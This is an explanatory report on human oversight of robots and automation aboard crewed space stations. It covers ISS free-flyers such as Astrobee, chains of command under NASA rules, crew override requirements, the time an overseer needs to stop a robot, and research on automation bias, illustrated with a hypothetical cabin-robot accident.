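# Human oversight of autonomous machines on crewed stations: accountability and accident investigation

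## What machines work on crewed stations, and what does it mean to answer for them?

A crewed space station is an orbiting laboratory where a few people live for months alongside machines that move cargo, steer the station and keep its air breathable. Human oversight of those machines means giving them commands, watching what they do and being able to stop them. Most of the experience comes from the International Space Station (ISS), which the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run together, usually with a crew of seven. The US agency, NASA, plans to retire the ISS in 2030, and Reuters reported in March 2026 that robotics is becoming a key technology for the commercial stations meant to follow. If one of these machines injures somebody, investigators have to work out what it did, and someone has to answer for it. Both are harder if the person assigned to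 watch the machine had other tasks at the same time.

### The machines

Crewed stations have long used external arms. The main one on the ISS, the 17-metre Canadarm2, moves equipment along the outside of the station and catches and releases cargo ships. It does little without a person. According to NASA, when the astronaut Mike Hopkins used the arm to release a Cygnus cargo ship on 18 February 2014, his colleague Koichi Wakata monitored data and kept in touch with mission control in Houston.

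Visiting vehicles need less human involvement. Russian Progress freighters and SpaceX's Dragon capsules normally guide themselves on the final approach to the docking port, while the crew and ground controllers watch and can call it off. More human control doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, however. A cosmonaut was steering a freighter by hand when it hit the Russian station Mir in 1997.

Unseen software also controls the ISS's attitude, or orientation in space, and runs the equipment that makes oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. It adjusts valves and spinning wheels all day without human approval, and a person typically steps in when a reading goes outside its limits.

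Free-flyers, small robots that move through the cabin under their own propulsion, share the crew's living space. NASA's Astrobee is a cube 30 centimetres wide that moves by blowing cabin air through twelve nozzles. Gohd (2026), in *Robot cube explores the International Space Station*, reports that there are three Astrobees, all launched in 2019, and that the programme was still active in November 2026. The University of Southern California says that it and the company Arkisys now take part in the programme too, so even a robot this small can involve several organisations.

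NASA defines "autonomy" as a system's ability to reach goals while operating independently of external control. By that definition, autonomy is a matter of degree, and a machine can have a lot of it for one task and none for another. With a human *in* the loop, the machine acts only when a person commands or approves the action, as with the release of Cygnus. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In one NASA example, ground controllers monitored two Astrobees as the robots docked themselves.

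A machine's operator is the person who commands it. Its overseer is the person, aboard or on the ground, assigned to watch it and intervene. The station operator is the organisation that runs the station.

### The Astrobee planning test

A test on the ISS in February 2025 gives a fairly exact picture of how people and software divide the work on a free-flyer today. The software in question was a planner, the program that finds a path from one point to another. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, treated planning as a search for the path that costs the least thruster effort:

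$$\text{minimise} \sum_{t=0}^{N} u_t^{\top} R\, u_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sd}(x_t) > \delta$$

Here $u_t$ is the force and torque at each time step, $R$ is a set of weights, $\mathrm{sd}(x_t)$ is the distance from the robot to an obstacle (negative in a collision), and $\delta$ is the clearance the robot must keep. The formula omits further constraints, which cover the start, the goal, the physics of a floating body and the limits on speed and thrust.

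Obstacles and rotation make this problem hard to solve directly. The solver begins with a guess, solves a simpler problem that approximates the original near that guess, and repeats from the new answer. The standard first guess is a straight line, a "cold start". The Stanford team trained a small neural network on about 13,000 solved problems from simulation to supply a better first guess, a "warm start". The solver still had to enforce every constraint afterwards.

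The session ran for four hours, and the crew spent 35 minutes setting up and packing away. Astrobee flew 18 trajectories twice each, once from a cold start and once from a warm start. Ground operators sent the start positions, goal positions and obstacles, which existed only in software so that a bad plan could not cause a collision. The operators could abort a run or take over by remote control, and a second Astrobee stayed on its dock as a spare.

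| Type of trajectory | Cold start: solver iterations (time) | Warm start: solver iterations (time) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 2,096 (8.3 s) | 2,357 (8.9 s) |
| With rotation | 634 (2.6 s) | 254 (1.1 s) |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 (14.3 s) | 2,106 (7.0 s) |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 (11.2 s) | 3,065 (12.7 s) |

Stanford University's own account, *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025), reports 50–60% faster planning, "especially in more challenging situations". This is right for rotation and for familiar obstacles, but the learned guess gave no benefit for unfamiliar ones. In most of those cases, the first guess broke a constraint, for instance by running through the obstacle, and the solver needed many iterations to repair it.

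Banerjee and colleagues also say that cold and warm starts led to the same final trajectory, but their cost figures fit that claim only loosely. With familiar obstacles, the average cost was 0.57 from a cold start and 0.39 from a warm one, almost a third lower. This suggests that the starting guess sometimes changed the path as well as the time it took to find it. The sample of 18 trajectories across four categories is too small to support either reading firmly, but an investigator would still want the starting guess in the log.

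The planner has a limit that is unrelated to learning and matters more for safety. Its clearance rule covers only the obstacles in its input, so if nobody has entered a box, the solver can return a path that meets every requirement and goes straight through it. (This applies to the planner alone; Astrobee's flight software has a separate mapping component.) The robot can also lose track of where it is. Astrobee finds its position by matching camera images against a stored map of the station, and where the module had few visual features, its estimates drifted even when the planned path was fine. The team added logic to abort a run when that happened.

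People chose the robot's goals and software chose its paths, so a human was in the loop for the goals and on the loop for the paths. Identifying those people is harder because the accounts differ. According to Stanford University, Banerjee sent instructions by video call to operators at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, who relayed them to the robot. Loeffler (2025), in *AI helps pilot free-flying robot around the International Space Station*, places the controllers at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Ames is more likely, since the research paper thanks the Astrobee operations team there. Stanford's page also credits the astronaut Sunita Williams with helping in the "supervision" of the experiments, but according to its main text, the astronauts stepped aside after the preparation. These discrepancies did no harm because nothing went wrong that day, but after an injury, investigators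 would need to resolve them early.

### Robots on the way

Astrobee is small and carried nothing in this test. The next free-flyer due on the ISS, a robot named Joy, has two arms. Icarus Robotics, a New York start-up, plans to send it up in early 2027. *Робот JOY отработал 22 минуты в невесомости перед отправкой на МКС* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a September article on a Russian technology site, says that each arm has seven degrees of freedom and that the robot had just completed 22 minutes of work in weightlessness.

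Voyager Technologies' press release, *Voyager Awarded Contract With Icarus Robotics*, says Joy's demonstration will focus partly on "validating autonomous navigation". Jamie Palmer, Icarus's chief technology officer, told The Debrief that human controllers on Earth will fly the robot during its first, year-long deployment, because direct control produces the data for training an autonomous model. He added that Joy may get some autonomy along the way if the data come in fast enough. The two accounts are compatible, but together they mean that Joy may go from having a human in the loop to having a human on the loop within a single mission. Anyone investigating an incident would have to establish which mode it was in at the time.

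Investigators would also have to determine which organization was responsible for what. Icarus builds the robot, Joy. Voyager, a contractor that manages missions for others, handles Joy's safety certification and planning and supports its operation in real time. NASA's controllers run the American side of the station around it.

Other projects are further off. NASA and Google are developing a robot that would fetch and position medical equipment on deep-space missions, where an exchange of messages with Earth could take up to 44 minutes. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* reported in November 2026 that, according to a Google executive, the robot succeeded 85% of the time at locating and moving a medical bag in laboratory trials. That task is far simpler than helping with an examination. Google calls the work a proof of concept, and no integrated, space-ready version has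 been confirmed. Under the plan, the crew's medical officer would handle diagnosis and treatment.

Honda and the space company Redwire are working on an automated laboratory assistant for commercial stations (Tomaswick, 2026, *Honda Wants to Put a Robotic Lab Assistant*). On the ground at Johnson Space Center, a robot arm has already moved cargo bags between a hatch and a bin, according to NASA. Carrying bags is dull and takes up crew time, so it is an obvious job for a robot.

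### An invented accident

In a hypothetical accident, ground control orders a free-flyer, larger and stronger than Astrobee, to carry a bag of supplies through a station module. The robot's map doesn't show an equipment case that somebody strapped to the wall earlier that day. The procedure assigns a crew member to oversee the trip, and she can stop the robot at any moment, but she has been called away to another task. A second crew member is working next to the case. The robot hits the case and swings round, and the bag crushes his hand against the case. Although the bag is weightless in orbit, it still has mass, so it can break fingers when it is moving.

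On paper this trip had a human on the loop. In the event nobody was watching.

The invented case combines problems that tend to arise separately in real investigations. The evidence comes from real events such as the Mir collision, and from staffed sites on Earth, including offshore installations and industrial plants, where people also work close to automated machinery and investigators can reach the scene.

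The everyday statement that the overseer "was responsible" is nearly useless because it could mean at least four things.

It could mean that she contributed to the outcome. This is causal responsibility, and it carries no judgement. The ground operator who sent the command has some of it, as do whoever strapped the case to the wall, the people who called the overseer away, and the designers who let the robot rely on a stored map. The injured man has a little too, because he was there. Objects can also be causally responsible, whether a robot or a loose bolt.

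Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone entitled to ask. The overseer is accountable for having left, though she may have had a good reason. The station operator is accountable for a procedure that let the trip go ahead without her, even though its managers never touched the controls.

Blaming the overseer goes further, because it means judging that she did something wrong and has no adequate excuse. That judgment depends on facts not yet given in the story: whether she could have refused the other task, whether she knew the robot was moving, and whether anyone had told her about the case.

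Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The law or a contract can make an organisation liable even when nobody blames it, and a person can deserve a lot of blame without owing any money. These questions are separate in practice as well as in theory, so an inquiry that has answered one hasn't necessarily answered the rest.

### What confinement changes

A space station has little room to fence off a robot as a factory can. For the Astrobee test, the planners modelled the working space of Kibo, the Japanese laboratory module, as a box measuring 1.5 by 1.7 by 6.4 metres, roughly half the volume of a small shipping container. People also pass through this space, and Banerjee recalled astronauts floating past while the robot flew as one of the pleasures of the day.

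Leaving is also hard. The crew go home in the spacecraft that brought them, which is also their lifeboat, so sending one injured person home generally means sending crewmates too. If the injury can be treated aboard, everybody stays. The man with the crushed hand then goes on living and working with the robot and the overseer who was absent, possibly for months. He and the overseer will give evidence about the accident while they are still living together, and they may soften what they say about each other or make it harsher.

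With a small crew, astronaut time is so scarce that it will determine when Joy starts work, as The Robot Report notes. Saving that time is a large part of the case for having robots aboard. The Astrobee test achieved four hours of operation with 35 minutes of crew time. An overseer who watched for the full four hours would use up most of the time saved, so whoever draws up the schedule always has a reason to let her do something else meanwhile. The schedule could well have made her absence in the invented accident likely, even if it may look like her own lapse.

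With so few people, one person may also hold several roles. Suppose the injured man had sent the robot on its trip himself. He would be its operator, the only witness and the victim, and his own account would be the main evidence on whether he had made a mistake. If he were also the crew's medical officer, the others would have to treat him with advice from the ground.

Investigators also cannot simply go and inspect the robot. The Robot Report points out that flights back from the ISS are rarer than flights to it, so the robot may stay in orbit for a long time after an accident. Until it returns, investigators have to rely on logs, video and the crew's inspections, and the crew member free to inspect it may be the overseer.

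## Who commands a station's machines?

On the ISS, a flight director on the ground normally has the final say over a robot. Flight directors in mission control direct the station's operations around the clock. The crew's commander outranks everyone else aboard but works under the flight director.

### What the commander can order

The partner agencies set out these ranks in a code of conduct for station crews, which has been in the US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Space Flight*, since December 2000. The code gives the commander authority over the crew, equipment, payloads and anything that happens on board. Robots come under "equipment" and "payloads", though the code doesn't use the word "robot".

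The commander may use any reasonable and necessary means to do the job, consistent with the flight director's authority. The commander needs the flight director's agreement to rearrange the crew's day, except to deal with a contingency, do urgent work that protects the crew or the station, or carry out critical flight operations. Outside those cases, the commander should run the mission as the flight director directs. A commander can therefore pull an overseer away from a robot to check a smoke alarm, but probably can't do so to get ahead on the inventory unless the flight director agrees.

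Other crew members can be in charge of a particular machine or task, but the commander remains "ultimately responsible, and solely accountable, to the Flight Director" for getting the work done. This establishes who reports to the flight director but not who deserves blame, and a crew member's own agency can still ask her to explain her actions. The arrangement also suits today's robots rather poorly, because when ground controllers fly a robot through the cabin, the commander answers to the flight director for work that the flight director's own side is doing.

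A crew member who breaks the code can lose future flight assignments. People NASA sends to the station can also face a fine or up to a year in prison for a wilful violation. Each of the other partners must make sure its own crew members follow the code. A panel of the partners decides before each flight who takes over if the commander can't continue.

### Who is at the controls

Most robot work on the ISS happens outside, and much of it needs nobody aboard. Shepherdson and Prosser (2025), of the Canadian space robotics company MDA Space, report in *From Past to Future* that crews and ground controllers use the station's external arms nearly every day. Controllers at Johnson Space Center in Houston and the Canadian Space Agency operate Dextre, a two-armed robot for fine repair work, entirely from the ground. Either they or the crew can operate Canadarm2. Operating the arms from aboard typically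 takes two astronauts, which is a good reason to have ground controllers do the work.

The arms performed about 55 operations a year before Dextre arrived in 2008 and have performed about 116 a year since. All work that starts on the same date counts as one operation, which can span up to three operator shifts. The person operating the arm may therefore change twice during one operation, and an investigator would need the handover notes to establish who was operating it at a given time.

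Crew and ground teams share some tasks, such as capturing a cargo ship, which Marquez describes in *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight*. Astronauts set up a workstation in the Cupola, a module surrounded by windows, and coordinate the capture with teams on the ground. Crews complained that they had at first received little guidance on arranging the workstation, and that the light outside was sometimes too bright or too dark to judge the spacecraft's motion. The ground teams responded quickly. The astronaut at the workstation was the operator, but how well she could do the job depended partly on the ground teams.

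A robot's developer has no rank in this chain of command and influences the robot mostly before launch. Even the Stanford researcher who led the Astrobee planning test had to go through NASA's operators.

### One robot task, step by step

The Astrobee test is a convenient task to follow through the chain, although the public record names few of the people who approved it.

The developer of any equipment bound for the ISS starts with a hazard analysis, writing reports on how the equipment could hurt someone and what would prevent that. The virtual obstacles in the Astrobee test were a precaution of that kind.

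A NASA-led safety panel then reviews the reports as the design matures. The developer and the panel's chair sign the finished versions, and the panel can block the equipment by withholding approval. NASA doesn't routinely publish these reports, so an outsider usually can't tell which hazards a panel considered or whether it assumed that a crew member would be watching.

The flight rules come next. In them, the partner agencies decide in advance what to do in foreseeable situations, so that nobody has to debate it during a mission. A rule might forbid a robot to move unless its overseer is present. The crew code requires astronauts to follow the flight rules and gives them the right to know about them, but it doesn't reproduce the rules. It also leaves the detailed division of roles between commander and flight director to the flight rules.

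Before launch, the commander leads the crew through training and represents them to the authorities in charge of training, medical matters, operations and the use of the station. On the day of the Astrobee test, the crew only had to set up and pack away the equipment, and the commander could have reassigned even that time if an urgent problem had come up.

NASA's operators on the ground sent the commands and also did the monitoring, because the astronauts had stepped aside. The flight director on duty had authority over the station throughout and could have refused to let the session start or continue. The commander's part in monitoring any such task is to keep the flight director fully and promptly informed of the station's configuration and what is happening on board. A robot that relies on a stored map depends on this information.

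Stopping a run does not require signed approval. The operators could abort it themselves. The commander could have ordered a stop to protect the crew, and anyone who questioned the order would have had to take it to the flight director afterwards. Other crew members normally need the flight director's authorisation before they alter or remove station property, but not if someone's immediate safety is at stake. That exception would seem to cover grabbing a robot and switching it off.

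### NASA's rules on manual control

These permissions are little use unless designers give the machine a means of being stopped. NASA addresses this through human rating, its process for deciding whether a space system is safe enough for people. The Administrator, who heads NASA, grants the certificate before the first crewed flight. The work is overseen by technical authorities, specialists whose funding is independent of the programme they check. If designers can't protect against a potentially catastrophic hazard with backups, those specialists and the director of Johnson Space Center must agree to another way of controlling it.

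NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) governs the certificate. NASA (2023) moved the technical requirements into a separate standard without changing them. Two of them concern control by the crew, and NASA also lists them in its guidance for software engineers:

- The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the system where this is necessary for the mission, or where it would prevent a catastrophic event or a forced early return to Earth.
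- The crew must be able to override higher-level software and automation manually, including automatic changes of mode, if the switch to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophic event.

The condition in the second requirement is sensible. If software is steadying a damaged spacecraft faster than any pilot could, handing over control might kill the crew. But the condition also means that somebody has to judge, years ahead, in which situations people will do worse than the machine.

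Both requirements concern the crew's ability to act, whereas the code of conduct governs whether they are allowed to. For example, an astronaut might have a stop button within reach while procedure requires her to leave stopping the machine to Houston.

The requirements also fit a cabin robot less well than a spacecraft. NASA defines the "crewed space system" as the parts that people occupy and that keep them alive, plus anything physically attached. A robot floating inside a module is arguably neither. NASA's *Spaceflight Human-System Standard*, whose human factors volume was revised in July (NASA, 2026), contains a better match. NASA's overview of the standard lists "Automation and Robotics Override and Shut-Down Capabilities" among the requirements for human rating. That title explicitly includes robotics and distinguishes taking over a machine from shutting it down.

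Another requirement is that the system must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophic event, even if something else has already failed. NASA uses "operator" here to mean anyone who commands or interfaces with the system, including people in control centres, so the requirement covers a wrong command from Houston. It is harder to say whether it covers an absent overseer, since she has taken no action.

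"Catastrophic" also has a high threshold. It means death, a permanent disability that ends someone's career, or the loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to either. Crushed fingers that heal fall below that threshold, so a designer could fully meet the requirement on operator mistakes and still build a robot that can break a crew member's hand.

The rules now in force are these:

| Rule | Current version | What it governs |
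|---|---|---|
| Crew code of conduct (14 CFR 1214.403) | Issued December 2000, in force July 2026 | Command and conduct on the ISS |
| *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (NPR 8705.2C) | July 2017 | Certification |
| *Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA-STD-8719.29) | December 2023 | Design, including crew override |
| *Spaceflight Human-System Standard*, volume 2 (NASA-STD-3001) | Revision F, July 2026 | Human factors, including robot shut-down |

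NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) covers missions farther from Earth and doesn't apply to the ISS. NASA issued the first edition of its main human-rating certification directive in 2003, after crews had lived on the ISS for more than two years. The rules are therefore a better guide to what NASA wants from new vehicles than to what every machine on the ISS can do.

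The word "autonomous" can also confuse readers of these documents, because in the 2023 standard it means independent of Earth. A spacecraft that astronauts fly by hand without help from the ground would count as autonomous, though it is nearly the opposite of a machine that pursues goals without external control.

### Why designers leave a person in charge

A NASA historical review lists manual control among the few human-rating requirements that always cause the most argument. According to the people Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*, some of the reasons have little to do with safety.

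In interviews, five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company, discussed how much autonomy to give a machine, and money came up constantly. One thought that developing autonomy usually costs more than it saves and said that very expensive missions faced pressure to keep autonomy to a minimum. Another expected it to pay off handsomely later, partly because companies would no longer have to train staff for operations that rarely happen.

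Acceptance mattered as well. Customers and colleagues were used to having people in control and wanted to feel that they could take control back, even where one interviewee thought this added nothing to safety. That interviewee's company had let people abort its robot's operations to build trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. Another interviewee's team gave astronauts a role the system didn't need, so they would feel involved during a long mission.

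The interviewees still expected humans to set goals and handle surprises, and one worried that many in the industry had a false sense of security about autonomy. One interviewee planned to rely on human control for a first mission and use the data to automate later ones. Icarus has announced the same plan for Joy, its two-armed free-flyer.

Five interviews can show that such motives exist but not how common they are. Most of the interviewees were managers or executives, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. A single researcher coded the transcripts. The claim that a human override adds nothing to safety is one person's opinion about their own product, and that person has an interest in selling autonomy.

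The abort button is still the most useful detail for an accident investigator. If a company adds a stop control to reassure people and the overseer then fails to press it, the investigator should find out whether the safety case ever relied on that control. Whether an overseer could have used it in time is a separate question.

### Commercial stations

The crew code applies to every ISS crew member, whichever partner sends them, but it rests on an agreement that governs only the ISS. The code won't carry over to the commercial stations due to replace the ISS, so their owners will have to create a chain of command by contract.

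Moving one bag on a commercial station may involve four organisations, which could complicate command. One company owns the station and employs the flight controllers. A second supplies the robot and may operate it from its own control room. A third, possibly a national space agency, employs the astronaut who is supposed to watch the robot. The fourth is the customer, who owns the bag, is paying for the experiment inside and wants it that day. On the ISS, the partner governments agreed that every crew member would obey the commander. On a commercial station, the robot supplier's controller has to obey the owner's flight director only if a written agreement requires it.

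Whether NASA's human-rating standard applies also depends on the arrangement. NASA treats a flight as its own mission if it keeps the authority to make mission decisions and the responsibility for crew safety, so the same robot in the same module might fall under the standard during one visit and outside it during the next. NASA hasn't finished adapting the standard. It accepted numerous comments from its own experts but left them for a later revision, which is meant partly to suit its commercial partnerships.

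Paying visitors complicate this further. NASA distinguishes crew, who are trained to monitor and control the vehicle, from passengers, who have no task to perform for it. The override requirement gives control to the crew, so a customer's scientist could spend a month working next to a robot that she has no training to stop.

The contracts between these companies are mostly private, so outsiders can't check who has the power to halt a robot. The simplest remedy would be a clause that names one person aboard and requires every company's controllers to obey that person's stop order at once.

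### The invented accident in the chain of command

Suppose the invented accident, in which an unwatched free-flyer crushes a man's hand against an equipment case, happened on the ISS.

The ground operator who sent the robot off was working under the flight director, who could have withheld permission for the trip. If the flight rules required an overseer, both needed a way to know that the overseer had left.

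The commander had to keep the flight director informed of the station's configuration, which includes a case newly strapped to a wall, but the commander may not have known about the case. The person who strapped it there may have needed the flight director's authorisation, depending on whether moving a case counts as altering station property. People move things around on a station all the time, and they are unlikely to ask permission for every box.

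The overseer's task gave her no special rank. If the commander called her away, the code required her both to obey and to follow the rules for the robot's trip. In an emergency, the commander could legitimately call her away, and the obvious next step was to tell the ground to stop the robot. For a routine job, the commander needed the flight director's agreement. If mission control gave her the other task, the people calling her away were also the people flying the robot.

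The injured man could have stopped the robot to protect himself if he had seen it coming, but nobody needed his consent to run it beside him. If he had been a subject in an experiment on how astronauts work with robots, he would have had to agree in writing beforehand and could have withdrawn at any moment without giving a reason. He had no such right on this trip because carrying supplies is ordinary work.

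The developer designed a robot that relied on a stored map, and the safety panel approved it, but neither had any authority on the day. The panel's signed reports would show whether it approved the design because it assumed a person would always be watching. The flight rules would show who had to halt the robot when that person left.

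## Can the person overseeing a machine stop it in time?

A person overseeing a machine can sometimes stop it in time. But distances inside a station module are so short that someone who has to notice the danger before acting will often be too late, even with a working stop button and full authority to press it.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

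- *Causal power.* She can make a real difference to the machine or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about what the machine is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. She needn't know everything.
- *Self-control.* She can choose an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep rules this out, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
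- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk, and no competing interest gets in the way.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. A person can have the controls and still fail to stop the machine in time, as happened to the cosmonaut steering the freighter that hit Mir in 1997.

In the invented accident, where an unwatched free-flyer crushes a man's hand, the overseer may have had good intentions, but she lost the other conditions when she left. A portable stop button would have restored only her causal power. She could have halted the robot from the next module, but she would not have known that she needed to.

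Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility too. An organisation that appoints an overseer but denies her one of these gets very little protection, although it can still blame her after an accident. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of this illusion of control in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the person who takes the blame. Overseers seem to sense the problem themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

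Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which people study a machine's behaviour over days or weeks and change its design or the way others use it. On a station, that could mean someone in Houston checking how often the robot's map is out of date. This takes no crew time, and the overseer doesn't have to react faster than the robot. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the overseer's job needs designing too, because people who find the work meaningful are more likely to do it properly.

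### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act turns much of this into a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
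- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it does
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These points cover power, knowledge and, less directly, self-control. Sterz and colleagues note that little in the text corresponds directly to intentions. The list also doesn't specify a response time, so a provider could install a working stop button that nobody can reach in time to stop the robot.

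The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. It's also unclear whether the Act covers a robot in orbit, and even if it does, a robot that carries bags may not count as high-risk.

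### Five seconds

A rough time budget shows how little room an overseer has. All the figures here are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a cabin robot. The time to spare is

$$t_{\text{spare}} = \frac{d}{v} - \left(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{brake}} + t_{\text{signal}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the person in danger and $v$ is the robot's speed. Suppose the free-flyer is 1.5 metres from the man's hand and moving at 0.3 metres per second. It arrives in 5 seconds. An overseer who is in the module and paying attention takes 2 seconds to notice the danger, 1 second to decide and 1.5 seconds to reach the stop control, and the robot takes 0.5 seconds to brake. That adds up to 5 seconds, so there is nothing to spare. (A robot that slows down evenly covers less ground while braking and would stop about 7 centimetres short, but nobody should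 plan a safety system around 7 centimetres.)

Half a second is also an optimistic braking time. If the robot and its bag have a combined mass of 100 kilograms, stopping them in that time takes 60 newtons, a large force for jets of cabin air to produce. Designers also can't rely on cutting the power, as they can with many factory machines, because an unpowered robot in weightlessness keeps drifting at the same speed until it hits something.

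Signal delay also affects an overseer on the ground, and it counts twice because she sees the robot late and her command then reaches it late. The table uses an assumed delay of one second for the ISS and the travel time of light for the Moon. For Mars, it uses the maximum of 22 minutes each way from Wu and Vera (2020), *Capability considerations for enhancing safety on long duration crewed missions*.

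| Overseer and robot | Delay, there and back | Time needed to stop | Distance the robot covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the same module | None | 5 s | 1.5 m |
| Overseer in Houston, robot on the ISS | 1 s | 6 s | 1.8 m |
| Overseer on Earth, robot near the Moon | 2.6 s | 7.6 s | 2.3 m |
| Overseer on Earth, robot near Mars | 44 min | 44 min | About 790 m |

The Astrobee planners' working space in the Kibo module was 6.4 metres long. Near Mars, a robot could cross that distance before a radio signal reached Earth, so a person on Earth could approve the trip beforehand or study it afterwards, but could not oversee it while it happened.

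### Crews without ground help

A crew far from Earth also loses the ground staff who now do most of the monitoring. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, count more than 80 experts monitoring ISS data from the ground each day, with over 600 years of combined system-specific experience. (Wu and Vera put normal operation at about 60 flight controllers; the two counts may not cover the same control rooms.) The crew typically can't see this data because monitoring it isn't their job. Ground controllers sometimes even operate the station's equipment to test a theory about a fault without the crew knowing.

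According to Buckland and colleagues, the ISS has had an average of 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control, and such problems occurred on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions. One of the roughly 30 risks to crews that NASA tracks is that the crew will be unable to keep the vehicle working. The agency rates this risk high for Mars and for longer lunar missions.

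Wu and Vera describe one such problem, which began on 11 December 2013 when fault-detection software switched off a pump and half of the station's external cooling shut down. Controllers traced the trouble to a valve, tried various ways to move it and shifted the heat load to the other cooling loop. The repair took two spacewalks and 14 days of round-the-clock support. A major anomaly can occupy up to 150 people, whereas a Mars crew might number four. The ISS alarm system distinguishes about 80 types of emergency and 800 types of warning, which include only those that engineers anticipated.

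This research mostly concerns failures that unfold over hours or days, when expertise matters most. Even on the ISS, 80 experts on the ground wouldn't help much if a robot were about to hit somebody. But the findings do bear on who will monitor the machines. Crews who have left monitoring to Houston for their whole careers will have to take it over, in addition to their other work, just as they move further from help.

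### Why attentive people miss things

The time budget assumed an overseer who was paying attention. Decades of research on automation give reasons to doubt that she would be.

Loss of vigilance is the most familiar reason a person may fail to stop a machine in time. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines the "vigilance decrement" as a rising probability of critical errors the longer someone spends on a task. The effect doesn't show up in every study. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) tested people in a simulator and in a real-world setting. Their reactions were expected to slow as they tired, but they reacted faster in the second drive, most likely because they had got used to the task.

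A run of successes may harm oversight more than an hour of boredom does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote computer programs. Some of its work was correct, some failed visibly, and some contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and they were often highly confident when they did. The same team had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it was doing well. Checking code is different from watching a robot, but a good cabin robot would succeed for weeks, and its overseer could easily relax in the same way.

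Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
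|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the veteran radiologists got more than half of those images wrong. They had the image in front of them and didn't have to decide within five seconds. The AI was fake, though, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine. A real product might be wrong far less often.

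Better automation won't necessarily fix this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate systems make automation bias worse, and that people can look straight at the evidence of an error without taking it in. Some people are less trusting of machines. MITRE (2021) describes an older experiment in which students used an automated aid only 35% to 50% of the time. In a follow-on with pilots, however, a third kept using the automation throughout the time it was failing.

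Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what will probably happen next. People lose it when a machine does the work for them, and the loss tends to become obvious only when they have to take over. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) says that automation helps while it works, but the more of the job it does, the more harm it causes when it fails. One of the experiments behind the talk used a robotic arm.

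In a newer space-robotics experiment, *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people collected simulated moon rocks in virtual reality while listening for signals that needed a response. They either steered the robotic arm with a joystick or looked at a target, pressed a button to confirm it and let the arm do the rest. The experiment measured where people looked rather than awareness itself. With the automated arm, their eyes moved between the main parts of the scene 28 times a minute instead of 50, and their workload rating on a standard NASA scale fell from 33 to 18. They did no worse on the listening task.

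This could mean that the automation spared people needless effort, or that they had stopped checking. An investigator looking at eye-tracking data after an accident would face the same ambiguity.

### What crews say they want

Astronauts are wary of handing over decisions. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, a doctoral dissertation, sent a survey to 123 people in NASA's offices for astronauts and analog astronauts, the latter being people who live in simulated missions on the ground. Of the 25 who completed it, none wanted fully autonomous decisions by AI. (Another two people answered the question about AI's role and then dropped out. They didn't want it either.)

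The survey described four scenarios, from routine checks to a hole in the hull that was leaking air. The most popular role for AI was an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision, although preferences varied somewhat between scenarios. Nearly everyone wanted a human override available at all times.

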